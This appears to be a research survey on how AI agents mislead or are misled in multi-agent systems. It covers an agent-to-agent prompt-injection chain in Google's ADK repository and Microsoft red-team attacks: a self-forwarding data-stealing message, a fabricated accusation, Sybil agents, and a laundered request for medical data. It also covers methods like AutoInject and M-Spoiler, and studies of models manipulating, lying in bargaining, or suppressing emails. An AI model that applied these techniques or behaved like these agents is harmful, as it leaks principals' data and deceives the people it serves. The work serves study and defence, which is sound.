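In August 2026, the security company Pillar Security described a way to use one AI agent to trigger another in Google's code repository for its Python Agent Development Kit, which developers use to build their own agents. Lisichkin (2026), in *I'll Just Call You*, calls it the first practical case of agent-to-agent exploitation in a production system.

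A triage agent read the changes that outsiders proposed to the code, and could comment on and label them. A second agent, built on Gemini, could review changes and carry out requests, but it responded only when a trusted member of the project addressed it in a comment. The triage agent posted under a user account with collaborator status, so the system would accept its comments as requests from a trusted person. An outsider could therefore command the second agent by getting the triage agent to address a request to it in a comment.

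Lisichkin tested this attack on a replica of the repository. At first, the triage agent ignored the request he had planted in a proposed change, because its instructions told it to follow the project's contribution guidelines. It complied when he presented the request as a step in those guidelines. The Gemini agent then accepted the comment and listed the tools it could use. Another researcher had already made the triage agent on the real repository post a planted phrase, which suggests the first half of the attack would have worked there.

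It is a stretch to say that one bot deceived the other. A person misled the triage agent about the project's procedure, and the agent passed on a request that it had no evident reason to think improper. The system then checked who had sent the comment, and the answer was correct. The check failed because it established which account had made the request without establishing whose idea the request was, which is what a record of provenance would have shown. (Longer chains of such go-betweens raise the same problem.)

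The second agent could edit other people's comments, submit reviews and change labels, but it could not add code to the repository. In Lisichkin's scenario, an attacker would use this access to make it look as if a maintainer had asked for a review of a malicious change and the Gemini agent had approved it. A human maintainer would still have had to merge the change, so Google declined to pay a reward, but it credited the finding and tightened the repository's security.

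Shortly after the first discovery, the project added agents that could write fixes for reported problems, and Lisichkin found a more serious version of the same flaw. An outsider's problem report could lead the public-facing agent to post the command reserved for trusted members. He demonstrated an attack that stole the triage account's long-lived access key, though he could not determine whether the key would have let an attacker change the main code directly. The project had removed the affected workflows by July 2, 2026. Google rated the impact as reduced because code from the public repository went through an internal import and review step before entering Google's own codebase. On July 21, Google confirmed that it had fixed the problem.

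## Manufactured agreement and unwitting go-betweens

In the Google repository, an outsider needed only one agent to reach another. Other deceptions need more agents, because they make a claim look widely shared or pass a request along until nobody can see where it began. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests of both methods on a live internal platform.

The platform had more than 100 agents, each acting for a human principal. They ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and variants of GPT-5. A timer woke every agent every few minutes, so they could act without a prompt, and they remembered earlier conversations. They posted in a public forum, sent private messages, scheduled meetings and traded goods for a digital currency. By the time of the tests, they had weeks of shared history.

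The platform already had some safeguards. Agents voted each other's contributions up or down, and an agent with a low score lost access to some tools. The platform also imposed a 30-minute wait between posts and limited tool use. These rules restrain an agent that misbehaves in its own name. In three of the four attacks, however, other agents carried out most of the attack, so the attacker risked little of its own reputation.

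### A message that passed itself on

In the first attack, the attacker sent one agent a message that looked like a relay game. It asked the agent to send back private data from its principal's wallet, choose another agent from the directory and forward the instructions. All six agents in the test group did so. The message then returned to the first agent and circulated for over twelve minutes, until the agents reached their limits on actions. It used more than 100 model calls, at the expense of the agents' principals. (Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, later wrote of messages passing through more than 100 agents, but the original report gives six agents and over 100 calls.)

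Each agent saw a message proposing a game that used only ordinary functions of the platform. For five of the six, it came from a peer with no record of misbehaviour. None could see how far the message had already travelled. But an agent didn't need to know anything about the rest of the network to refuse to send a stranger the private wallet data it had been entrusted with. The failure was prompt injection, which spread through the network.

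Each agent forwarded the message to only one other, so a single refusal would have ended the chain. If every agent had a 10% chance of refusing, the message would get past six agents 53% of the time but past 50 agents only 0.5% of the time. An attacker could avoid this by asking each agent to forward the message to several others. With two recipients each, the message would tend to keep spreading as long as more than half of the agents complied. One unbroken chain of six agents is therefore weak evidence of how far the message would have spread among 100.

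*Agents of Chaos* describes a slower loop, from an exercise in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a handful of agents that had email, a chat server and control of their own machines. One researcher told two agents, neither of them the researcher's own, to answer each other's messages with a thought and a follow-up question. The exchange went on for at least nine days, whereas an earlier attempt to get the same two agents talking had ended by itself after six minutes.

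### A false accusation

In the second attack, the attacker got a reputable agent to post on the forum that another agent was behaving suspiciously. It then nudged a few others to vote for the post and add invented support, without posting anything itself. The thread drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and the accuser alone wrote 108 of them. Other agents made up evidence, such as a claim that the accused had been probing for access permissions. One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes.

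An agent that arrived late saw a warning from a respected member, many apparent witnesses and a favourable vote. If the witnesses had been independent, believing them would have been sensible, and passing on a security warning seems helpful to others. The agent could not see that the attacker had prompted some of the support or that other commenters were making up details. The accuser's principal had neither written nor approved the post, and nothing in the thread pointed to the attacker.

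The number of comments is a better measure of how active the agents were than of whether they believed the accusation. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) studied nine days of activity on Moltbook, a social network restricted to AI agents. They classed 88.8% of comments as shallow and found that adversarial posts attracted six times as much engagement as normal ones. Many of the 299 comments may likewise have been replies that any prominent thread would attract. A better measure of belief would be whether other agents stopped trading or sharing information with the accused, but Microsoft Research does not report this.

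In *Agents of Chaos*, an accusation did reach people outside the conversation. A researcher posing as an agent's owner told it that a named person was threatening violence. The researchers had made this person up. The agent emailed the warning to its whole contact list, and within minutes several recipients were asking about it.

### Three agents with one owner

Sybil agents are several identities that one party runs and presents as independent. The attacker in the third case registered three of them under official-sounding names, using only the ordinary sign-up process. Each told the target about the same fictitious audit in different words and named the other two as fellow auditors who could confirm it, so a target that checked with them would still be asking the attacker.

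Many agents complied. One heard from all three accounts within eight seconds and replied with the names of five agents it had corresponded with, a summary of each conversation, timestamps and message counts. Another ran a function that added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions, a change that could affect its behaviour long after the conversation ended. The targets saw three accounts that agreed and references that checked out. They had followed the usual advice to seek a second source, but they relied on one that the first source had chosen.

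Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, gives an exact condition for when another report adds nothing. Let Θ be the fact in question, R the reports an agent already has and Z a new one. The new report is worthless as evidence if

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

where I is the mutual information, the amount by which learning Z reduces uncertainty about Θ for someone who already knows R. Suppose the target first gives the audit a 20% chance of being real, which is odds of 1 to 4, and that such a message is three times as likely to arrive if the audit is real. One message raises the odds to 3 to 4, or 43%. Three independent messages would raise them to 27 to 4, or 87%. If one party wrote all three, the second and third change nothing, and the right answer is still 43%.

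Bara also proves that no method can always tell from the reports alone whether they come from one source or several, since either can produce the same texts. In an experiment with synthetic documents, language models wrote up to 32 reports on a single source. When a program combined the reports as if they were independent, its stated margin of error contained the true value 94% of the time with one report and 26% of the time with 32. The output of a tool for grouping similar reports changed greatly with the wording but hardly at all when the number of real sources changed fourfold, so the attacker's varied wording would probably have defeated it.

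Honest agents can make the same mistake without any Sybils. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their owner and saying an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. Both agents rightly refused to believe this, but they checked by asking the chat account, and an impostor would also have vouched for it. Each agent then treated the other's agreement as further confirmation, although both relied on the same account.

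New identities are easy to create. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million Moltbook agents, or roughly 88 agents each. Running many agents is deceptive only when they are presented as unconnected. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) looked for signs of this in a live reputation system for agents by flagging reviewers whose accounts had received their first funds from the same source. Removing the flagged reviews rarely just changed an agent's score and more often left the agent with no reviews at all. Shared funding doesn't prove manipulation, but a reputation based entirely on such reviews is a weak reason to trust an agent.

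### A request that changed hands

In the fourth case, a principal had given its agent sensitive details: a disability accommodation, a medical schedule, a preferred pharmacy and an emergency contact. The attacker told a second agent to act as the first agent's "onboarding buddy", ask about its setup and report back, and never contacted the first agent directly. The second agent wrote its own friendly introduction and expanded the request into a questionnaire instead of forwarding the instruction. Over five messages, the first agent disclosed all four details, and the second passed them to the attacker.

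The go-between had a helpful-sounding job and no obvious sign that the appointment was false. The target saw a peer offering help, with no mention of the attacker. If the go-between believed the appointment was real, this is another relayed lie, but it is harder to trace because it was reworded. In the relay game, every agent received the same instructions, so an investigator could search for copies. Here, a search for the attacker's words would find nothing after the first step, and only a record of who had messaged whom would connect the attacker to the target.

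Microsoft Research gives no success rate for this attack. The attacker may have needed a go-between only to hide its own role, since the target might have disclosed the data if asked directly. In the simulated community of *Got a Secret?* (2026), agents began volunteering details such as their principals' employers and health after only a neutral opening post, and later replies added family history that nobody had requested.

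### Resistance that emerged

Some agents in the Sybil test resisted. One answered that "a chorus is not a credential", and another called the approach "social engineering by consensus". Both distinguished the number of messages from the strength of the evidence, as Bara's condition requires.

A few agents also became more cautious over time. One had only a generic instruction to protect its principal's private data, yet it began to post regular warnings about suspicious content. Another wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post on the forum. Other agents later echoed the manifesto's language when they refused attacks that had worked before, and newcomers adopted its norms before they had faced an attack.

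In a smaller example from *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher separately asked two agents to move a file. One refused and the other complied. The agents then posted summaries of their day in a shared channel and, without being told to, discussed the request. The agent that had refused warned that it fitted a pattern of probing, and the other agreed to stop complying.

Harmful rules can spread through the same channels. Another researcher in that exercise persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for its chat server and kept the ability to edit the document. The researcher later added instructions to try to shut down other agents. The agent followed them and also shared the document with another agent without being asked. On Microsoft's platform, agents that echoed the manifesto and agents that joined the false accusation were both responding to a popular post about security. The spread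 of a good norm among agents is therefore weak evidence that they can recognise a norm as good.

### What case studies can establish

A single success proves that an attack is possible. *Agents of Chaos* states that its purpose is to provide such proof, not to estimate failure rates. Microsoft's cases also provide it, since a message circulated without further help from the attacker and private data reached someone who should not have had it.

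They don't show how often this would happen. Microsoft Research writes that "many" agents complied with the Sybils and that "a subset" resisted, without saying how many the attacker approached. They also don't show what caused the later resistance. By the time the manifesto spread, agents had also seen more attacks and more discussion of them, so they might have grown cautious anyway. Testing the manifesto's effect would require a second copy of the platform without it.

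Microsoft Research says that testing agents in isolation could not reproduce any of these patterns. This is true of the loop and the pile-on as a whole, but researchers can test many of the decisions inside them one agent at a time. For example, they could send the relay message to a single agent or have three scripted auditors approach it, and repeat the trial a hundred times.

A failed attack is even less informative than a successful one. In *Agents of Chaos*, several researchers tried and failed to impersonate an agent's owner. One then took control of the agent by changing a display name and opening a new private channel, where the agent had no memory of its earlier suspicions.

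### Resistance in a simulated market

Microsoft's earlier marketplace experiments did include a controlled comparison. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), assistant agents bought meals or building work for customers from agents representing businesses. In the control condition, a business described itself honestly. In the others, it used fake credentials, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, or one of two prompt injections. The researchers ran each condition five times and counted how many of three possible payments the business received.

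Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also mostly resisted them, though the stronger injection earned a restaurant an average of 1.6 payments from Gemini. Injections often redirected every payment from GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B to the manipulative business. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B also paid more to businesses with fake credentials or reviews.

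Every model, including those that resisted false claims, favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. In some conditions, Sonnet 4.5 never chose a later one. A poor business could therefore win customers by replying first, without making false claims.

An agent that resists familiar tricks may still fall for strange ones. Huang, Payne and colleagues generated about 30,000 negotiating strategies from 2,500 Wikipedia articles. Many of the strategies were absurd, such as citing an invented treaty that capped the price of coffee beans. They gave the strategies to a buyer and counted how often the seller accepted a deal worse than walking away. GPT-5 never accepted such a deal in 1,000 ordinary rounds against itself, but it did in 0.5% of rounds against these strategies. The rate was 0.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 17.1% for Qwen3-4B. At a rate of 0.5%, a buyer who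 could try 200 different strategies would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Huang and colleagues contrast Sonnet 4.5's near immunity in the marketplace with GPT-5's failures in the network. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the network, because the network ran no Claude models and the attacks were different. GPT-4.1 did well in the marketplace and was also used in the network, but Microsoft Research does not break down the network results by model.

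### Whether resistance carries over to networks

*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) provides a cleaner test, though with small teams instead of a large population. It used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two coding products in which a strong model can delegate work to a cheaper one. The agents had to answer questions using a store of files that contained forged records. A careful reader could spot each forgery because it was older than the record it supposedly corrected and lacked a reference line found in every genuine record. The table shows how many of 180 answers followed the forgery.

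| Product and forgery | Strong model reads the files | Weaker model reads them alone | Strong model delegates to the weaker one | Strong model delegates to an equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, false note by an expert | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, several forgeries combined | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, false note by an expert | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

The strong models' resistance largely disappeared when a weaker agent read the evidence for them. Delegating to an equally strong model did no harm, so delegation alone did not cause this. The paper's title slightly overstates the result, because in the second row the team made far fewer errors than the weaker model did alone. Strong models were also sometimes misled when they read the files themselves. One forged correction notice misled Codex's strong model in 172 of 180 such cases, so delegation could not make the result much worse.

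Part of the explanation resembles the fourth Microsoft case, in which a go-between's rewording removed the warning signs. With the combined forgeries, Claude Code's strong model detected the missing reference every time it opened the forged file, but the weaker model's summary mentioned the problem in only 96 of 180 cases. In 21 of those 96, the strong model still accepted the false answer.

In a separate simulation, five strong models each received a report from an agent that an attacker had misled. They repeated the agent's error in 751 of 757 cases when they had only the report, but made no errors in 780 trials when they could also see the original source. A model with only the report can hardly avoid repeating the error, so the result reflects what the models could see more than how gullible they were.

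Across 18 models, Wang and Mannby found that those least swayed by a peer's bare assertion tended to be the most easily misled by a forged document (rank correlation −0.76). Claude Sonnet 5 never gave in to the peer but accepted the forged document every time, while Llama 3.1 8B gave in to the peer 51% of the time and accepted the document 8% of the time. A developer who tested models only with peer assertions would therefore tend to choose one that is easily misled by forged documents.

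How a team divides its work also affects its safety. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* found that models which refuse a harmful task when they see all of it may carry out their share when an orchestrator splits it up. No arrangement was safest in every test. The star topology was the riskiest in a web-browsing test but the safest multi-agent design in two others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accordingly advises organisations to test agents together even if each has passed its own safety evaluation. Such tests could also reveal protection that single-agent tests miss, such as one agent's refusal stopping a harmful request before it reaches the others.

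## How a test is built

Wang and Mannby could rule out delegation as the sole cause of their teams' errors because they also ran teams whose delegate was as strong as the model delegating to it. Every controlled test of deception needs comparisons like this. Researchers have to plan them before the test starts, when they also choose the harm to look for, the adversary's powers, the environment, the targets, and how to create the misleading agent.

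### The harm and the threat model

A test is more useful when it measures a harm that somebody can check, such as a reviewer approving a program that fails its specification. Two testers could disagree about whether a team of agents behaved unsafely, but not about whether this happened.

Catalogues of past failures can suggest harms to test for. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* adds seven categories, based on a year of attacks by the company's red team on deployed agents to find their weaknesses. One is inter-agent trust escalation, in which a compromised agent claims a false identity or permissions it doesn't have, and the orchestrator fails to check. Another is session context contamination, in which an adversary plants material early in a long session that biases the agent's later reasoning, although no single step looks wrong. Microsoft warns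 that testing a model by itself will not reveal either problem.

The harm being tested also determines how long a trial must be. Testing whether an orchestrator accepts a false claim of permission takes only one message and one decision, but testing for session contamination takes many steps.

The threat model then sets the adversary's position and powers. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared positions in two systems that write code. In Camel, where one agent gives instructions and another carries them out, the team solved 25.3% of programming problems with a faulty instructor and 29.3% with a faulty worker. In MetaGPT, it solved 22.0% with a faulty product manager and 26.8% with a faulty engineer. Both results suggest that an adversary does more damage when it directs other agents, but the gaps are only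 seven or eight problems out of 164.

### The environment

The environment consists of the task, the tools, the channels and the information each agent can see. The task needs a right answer that the researchers know, and they must decide whether the target can find it without the adversary's help.

A test's result may depend on whether the target can look again, because a second look could let it recover from a false message that would defeat a target with only one chance. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) support this in *When Messages Go Wrong*, although they studied accidental faults, such as lost or incomplete messages, and not deception. In one group of website administration tasks, they deleted a message that brought data back to the agents. In 82 of 110 runs, the agents later received another table of data, and 74 of those runs succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed.

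### Four ways to create a misleading agent

The simplest method is to give a model an adversarial role in its prompt, as Amayuelas and colleagues did in their debates. The model chooses its own words and can answer objections, much as a real adversary would. But it may refuse the role, forget it or play it badly, so its success depends as much on how well it plays the role as on how easily the targets are misled.

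*Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* (McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models the same hand-written role, an engineer who slips subtle bugs into a program. Qwen 3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters solved 23.2% of the problems whether its engineer was honest or malicious. The version with 27 billion parameters solved 97.6% with an honest engineer and 43.9% with a malicious one. A model that rarely writes working code has little to sabotage, so the small model's unchanged score doesn't show that its team resisted sabotage.

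A new role can also change behaviour for reasons unrelated to malice. Under one set of prompts, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters solved 40.2% of the problems with the malicious engineer and 30.5% with the honest one. McAllister and colleagues suggest that the more detailed malicious prompt kept the small model on task. An honest control therefore needs a prompt about as long and detailed as the adversary's.

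AutoTransform, one of two methods that Huang and colleagues introduced, uses a language model to turn an honest agent into a faulty one. The model identifies the agent's task from its role description, lists ways to make errors that other agents would miss, and rewrites the description to include them while keeping the agent's normal duties. The result resembles an agent from a corrupt supplier that does its job well enough to stay in the team. The method works for any role, but researchers cannot set how many errors the agent will make. Agents running on GPT-3.5 gradually stopped following the instruction to make errors and obeyed peers who asked for corrections. When McAllister and colleagues tried AutoTransform, it often wrote inconsistent or ambiguous roles, which models refused at varying rates, so they used a fixed role instead.

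AutoInject, the other method, leaves the agent honest and corrupts its messages after it has written them. Researchers set two rates: Pₘ, the probability that a message receives errors, and Pₑ, the share of lines or sentences changed in such a message. On average, the share of all lines with an inserted error is

Pₘ × Pₑ

By default, every message contains errors (Pₘ = 1), and the errors affect a fifth of its lines (Pₑ = 0.2). Setting Pₘ to 0.2 and Pₑ to 0.4 corrupts 8% of all lines. Swapping the two values corrupts the same share but spreads the errors over more messages. Huang and colleagues found that raising the number of faulty messages did more harm than raising the number of errors in each. In three of the six systems they tested, performance improved when Pₑ rose from 0.4 to 0.6, because the errors became so obvious that other agents asked for corrections.

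Researchers can also choose the type of error. A syntactic error breaks the rules of the programming language, while a semantic error, such as starting a loop at 1 instead of 0, leaves a program that runs but does the wrong thing. Semantic errors did more damage, since they look like ordinary code.

AutoInject gives researchers precise control and realistically models a tampered channel or an unreliable agent. It is less suited to modelling a liar because, unlike an adversary, the agent has no reason to defend the inserted error and will usually fix it when a peer points it out. The method therefore tests how well a team catches mistakes but provides little evidence of how well it resists persuasion.

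The choice of method can change the result. With GPT-3.5, AutoTransform lowered average performance by 11.4% and AutoInject by 12.1%. With GPT-4o, the figures were 18.2% and 11.3%. GPT-4o, the stronger model, was better at following AutoTransform's instruction to make hidden errors. Its ability made no such difference with AutoInject, which uses a separate program to insert them.

### Inputs optimised against simulated peers

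An attacker might not control any agent in the team. In *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) assume that the attacker knows one agent's model, including its internal parameters, but nothing about the others. Their method, M-Spoiler, searches for text that makes the known agent reach a wrong answer and keep defending it when the other agents object.

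M-Spoiler simulates a discussion to search for misleading text. One copy of the known model acts as a stubborn peer that keeps arguing for the right answer, and another copy picks the most stubborn of its replies. The search favours text that still misleads despite these objections. The researchers then add that text to the input of a real discussion with different models.

In the main test, two agents decided whether a request was harmful or safe, and the attack succeeded if both called a harmful request safe. Qwen2 was the known agent. The table compares M-Spoiler with no attack and with a standard attack that optimises the text against Qwen2 alone.

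| Qwen2's partner | No attack | Optimised without peers | M-Spoiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another Qwen2 | 0% | 96% | 99% |
| Llama 3 | 0% | 73% | 97% |
| Llama 2 | 0% | 26% | 58% |
| Mistral | 0% | 15% | 20% |
| Guanaco | 2.5% | 7% | 15% |
| Vicuna | 2.5% | 7% | 8% |

The two comparison columns separate the effect of rehearsal from the effect of the attack itself. Rehearsal helped greatly against Llama 2 and Llama 3 but hardly at all against Vicuna, so success against one model doesn't reliably predict success against another. The attack also weakened as the group grew, in tests with up to 101 agents.

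M-Spoiler realistically assumes that an outsider may know one public model in a team but not the rest. Its need for that model's parameters is less realistic, because attackers can obtain them only for open models. Most of the models tested had 7 or 8 billion parameters and are now old. A filter that rejects improbable text worked against the standard attack, but not against a variant with more natural wording. Human readers easily recognised the resulting arguments as unconvincing.

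In this design, the attacker misleads the known agent, which then argues sincerely for the wrong answer. The test therefore combines an attack on one agent with persuasion of the others, and researchers who record only the final verdict cannot tell which part failed.

### Targets and comparison runs

Targets should have the same model, instructions and tools as the agents the test is meant to represent. Researchers also have to decide whether to warn the targets. A warning made a large difference to the engineering leader in Wiesmeier and colleagues' study.

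If the adversary and the targets share a model, changing that model changes both sides at once. McAllister and colleagues ran every role on the same model, so their larger saboteurs also faced larger reviewers. Varying the adversary while keeping the targets fixed shows which models mislead best, and varying the targets while keeping the adversary fixed shows which are easiest to mislead.

A run without an adversary should differ from the main run only in the adversary's behaviour. Zhou and colleagues sent messages in their clean runs through the same interception software as in the main runs, but it passed them on unchanged. They also checked that each planned fault reached its target. Of 16,200 planned faults, 318 never did, usually because the run had already ended. Counting those runs would have made the teams look more robust than they were.

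An honest control can't separate the effect of falsehood from the effect of disagreement, because an adversary introduces both. Disagreement alone can change a group's answer, sometimes for the better. Huang and colleagues found that inserted errors raised one debating system's score on a text evaluation task by 12.1%. In some cases, an obvious error made other agents recheck the work and fix an existing bug. In others, a strange answer interrupted a discussion in which copies of one model kept repeating themselves.

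Researchers can replace the adversary with an honest dissenter, an agent that has genuine evidence for a different view and reports it truthfully. If the targets change their answers as readily for the dissenter as for the adversary, they may be reacting only to disagreement.

The dissenter must also keep to its position. In a sample debate published by Zaman and colleagues, the agent defending a true historical claim conceded in the second round that jurors should judge it false. One juror's belief in the claim fell from 85% before the debate to 5% after the concession. Because the adversary had persuaded the defender as well as the juror, the result doesn't show how the juror would have responded to a defender that held firm.

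### What Huang and colleagues found about teams

Huang and colleagues used AutoTransform and AutoInject to compare three team structures, each represented by two existing systems. Agents form a chain in a linear team and are all connected to each other in a flat team. In a hierarchical team, a higher-level agent oversees others that also talk to each other.

| Structure | Systems | Drop in performance with one faulty agent |
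|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | MAD, AgentVerse | 5.5% |
| Flat | Camel, SPP | 10.5% |
| Linear | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | 23.7% |

The order was the same for both methods, with GPT-3.5 and with GPT-4o. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchy's resilience to a senior agent that sees several versions of an answer and can reject a bad one.

The drop in performance also depended on the task. It was 22.6% in programming and 9.9% in maths, but only about 5% in translation and in judging texts. This complicates the comparison between structures, because one of the linear systems and one of the flat systems were tested only on programming, so it may count for more in the linear and flat averages than in the hierarchy's.

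Later work suggests that the structure's name matters less than whether any agent can correct errors. McAllister and colleagues began with a chain in which a reviewer could report bugs but no agent could fix them. When they kept the chain but let a final agent repair the program, the damage from the malicious engineer on the largest Qwen model fell from 53.7 percentage points to 0.6, or from 88 problems to one. However, the problems were short, and the malicious engineer did not adapt to the reviewer.

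Zhou and colleagues found a different ranking of team structures. Under communication faults, their flat team succeeded in 53.0% of runs, compared with 3.3% for the linear team and 3.2% for the hierarchy. The hierarchy's supervisor had only one worker, so it had no second answer to compare with the first. The flat team had an extra channel that carried the worker's evidence directly to the final agent, and almost all of its advantage came from faults that this channel bypassed. This channel would not help against a lying worker, which could send the same falsehood along both routes.

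Huang and colleagues also tested two defences. The Challenger adds to each agent's role an instruction to question what it receives. The Inspector is an extra agent that reads every message and corrects errors. The table shows the percentage of programming problems that Self-collaboration, a chain of three agents, solved with each defence.

| Defence | No faulty agent | AutoTransform | AutoInject |
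|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Challenger | 74.6 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Inspector | 76.4 | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| Both | 76.8 | 75.0 | 73.8 |

With both defences, the team recovered 31.7 of the 32.9 points it had lost to AutoTransform, which is the paper's headline figure of 96.4%. The defences barely affected performance when every agent was honest, though they require extra computation. The faulty agent did not know about the defences, and the researchers assumed that the Inspector was honest. An adversary in the Inspector's place could rewrite every message in the team.

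### Testing whether a model chooses to mislead

In all these experiments, researchers either told an agent to mislead or introduced the falsehood themselves. To test whether a model chooses to mislead, researchers have to give it a reason to do so and an honest alternative, without telling it which to choose.

Zaman and colleagues ran the broadest test of this kind, with 13,590 scenarios in six environments. The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. (The paper's technical appendix lists the API names of GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 for two of these, so their results may belong to older models.)

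| Environment | The tested agent's situation | What the researchers measured | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Splits 100 tokens with a copy of itself, in proportion to the value each says it places on them | How often it overstates its value by more than 10% | 5,400 |
| Debate | Argues the false side of a claim before three jurors | Whether the jurors' average belief moves at least 10 points its way | 4,140 |
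| Village Commons | Decides how much to pay into a pool that six agents share | The share of its tokens that it keeps | 540 |
| Sales | Answers a buyer's five factual questions about a product | The share of answers that are misleading or false | 1,350 |
| Committee | Rates four candidates while secretly tied to one | How much higher it rates that candidate than comparable ones | 1,080 |
| Inbox Triage | Sorts a user's email under hidden pressure to suppress a topic | How much more often it mishandles emails on that topic than others | 1,080 |

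The researchers varied each environment along three axes: framing, incentive and difficulty. Framing had five levels: the instructions forbade manipulation, encouraged cooperation or service to the user, gave no such guidance, encouraged self-interest, or permitted manipulation. Incentive had three levels, from none to high. Difficulty also had three, based on how much the situation hindered the agent's goal. In Sales, for example, the product ranged from good to severely defective. Each environment therefore had 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 combinations.

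### Why one task does not predict another

Zaman and colleagues ranked the six models by how much they manipulated when the instructions permitted it, and compared the rankings from the first five environments. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which for six models without ties is

ρ = 1 − Σd² / 35

where d is the difference between a model's ranks in two environments. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. The average over the ten pairs of environments was 0.055. Four pairs had negative correlations, the lowest being −0.60 between Debate and Village Commons, and no pair exceeded 0.55.

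A model that manipulates more than others in one environment is therefore not reliably worse in another. Zaman and colleagues conclude that models have no stable tendency to manipulate, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. With six models, a single correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the study could easily miss modest relationships between particular tasks.

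The environments also measure different kinds of behaviour. Keeping tokens in Village Commons is selfish but doesn't necessarily mislead anyone. The Committee score comes from private ratings the agent gives before the discussion starts. In Debate, the agent must argue the false side, so the score reflects persuasive skill more than a choice to deceive. A model with a stable tendency to lie could therefore rank differently across these environments.

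A score can count a lie that deceived nobody. In one sample from Bargaining, a copy of Claude Opus 4.7 whose true value was 1 told its counterpart that its value was below 10. The counterpart proposed that both state 80 to get an even split. The first copy agreed, and the scorer recorded a lie.

### Claims about facts and about future actions

For each environment, Zaman and colleagues calculated a slope showing how strongly manipulation responded to each axis. The table gives the average size of that slope across the six models. The numbers can be compared only within a row.

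| Environment | Type | Framing | Incentive | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Future actions | 0.112 | **0.250** | 0.034 |
| Village Commons | Future actions | **0.168** | 0.054 | 0.023 |
| Debate | Facts | 0.007 | 0.014 | **0.056** |
| Sales | Facts | 0.026 | 0.010 | **0.087** |
| Committee | Facts | 0.327 | 0.181 | **0.603** |
| Inbox Triage | Future actions | **0.104** | 0.079 | 0.017 |

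The types come from the philosopher John Searle's distinction between assertive statements, which describe the world, and commissive statements, which commit the speaker to an action. Zaman and colleagues also count manipulative actions, such as hiding an email, as commissive. Difficulty had the largest effect in the three environments about facts, while framing or incentive had the largest effect in the three about actions.

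A plausible explanation for this pattern is that a seller with an excellent product has nothing to hide, whatever its instructions, while a seller with a defective one must either disclose the defects or mislead the buyer. Instructions can more easily influence a seller that faces this choice. If so, difficulty partly measures the opportunity to mislead as well as the willingness.

The paper treats overstating one's value in Bargaining as commissive, but this classification is open to question because the agent is making a false claim about a present fact. If Bargaining were grouped with the factual environments, it would not fit the pattern, since incentive had the largest effect there.

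To check the pattern, the researchers added Inbox Triage after studying the other five environments. They classified it as commissive and registered three predictions before running it: that framing would have at least twice the effect of difficulty, that verbal incentives would have an average slope below 0.10, and that framing would have the largest effect of the three axes. All three held, and framing had 6.1 times the effect of difficulty.

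A successful prediction is better evidence than a pattern that researchers notice afterwards, but this is only one new environment. Across all six environments, the difference between the two types was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.106) when the analysis allowed for results from the same environment being related. Two more general predictions about Inbox Triage failed. One was that at least five of the six models would hardly ever suppress emails when told not to let the topic matter. Llama's suppression score under that instruction was 0.198, where 0 means no bias against the topic.

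The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Claude's suppression score was zero in nearly every condition, while Llama's reached 0.72 when the instructions permitted suppression. Zaman and colleagues conclude that stating an incentive in a prompt has little effect, but in Inbox Triage the stated incentive affected Gemini and Grok about as much as framing did. The numerical penalty in Bargaining had a clearer effect. When it made lying unprofitable, the five models that reason before answering almost stopped lying, while Llama barely changed.

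The study did not measure whether the models recognised that they were in a test, so their behaviour in real use could differ.

### A test of a code reviewer

The coder and reviewer example can now become a full test. An earlier finding affects its design. Huang and colleagues showed that a comment saying a bug had been fixed could lead all six of their systems to accept code that was still wrong.

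The other finding comes from *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026), which asked six models to look for security flaws in 247 vulnerable files and 250 patched ones. The models saw the same files with five different descriptions, ranging from a claim that a particular flaw was present to a claim that the code was free of it. The table shows how often three of the models reported a flaw.

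| Model | Vulnerable, neutral description | Vulnerable, described as free of the flaw | Patched, neutral description | Patched, described as free of the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 97% | 4% | 97% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 76% | 96% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96% | 89% | 88% | 71% |

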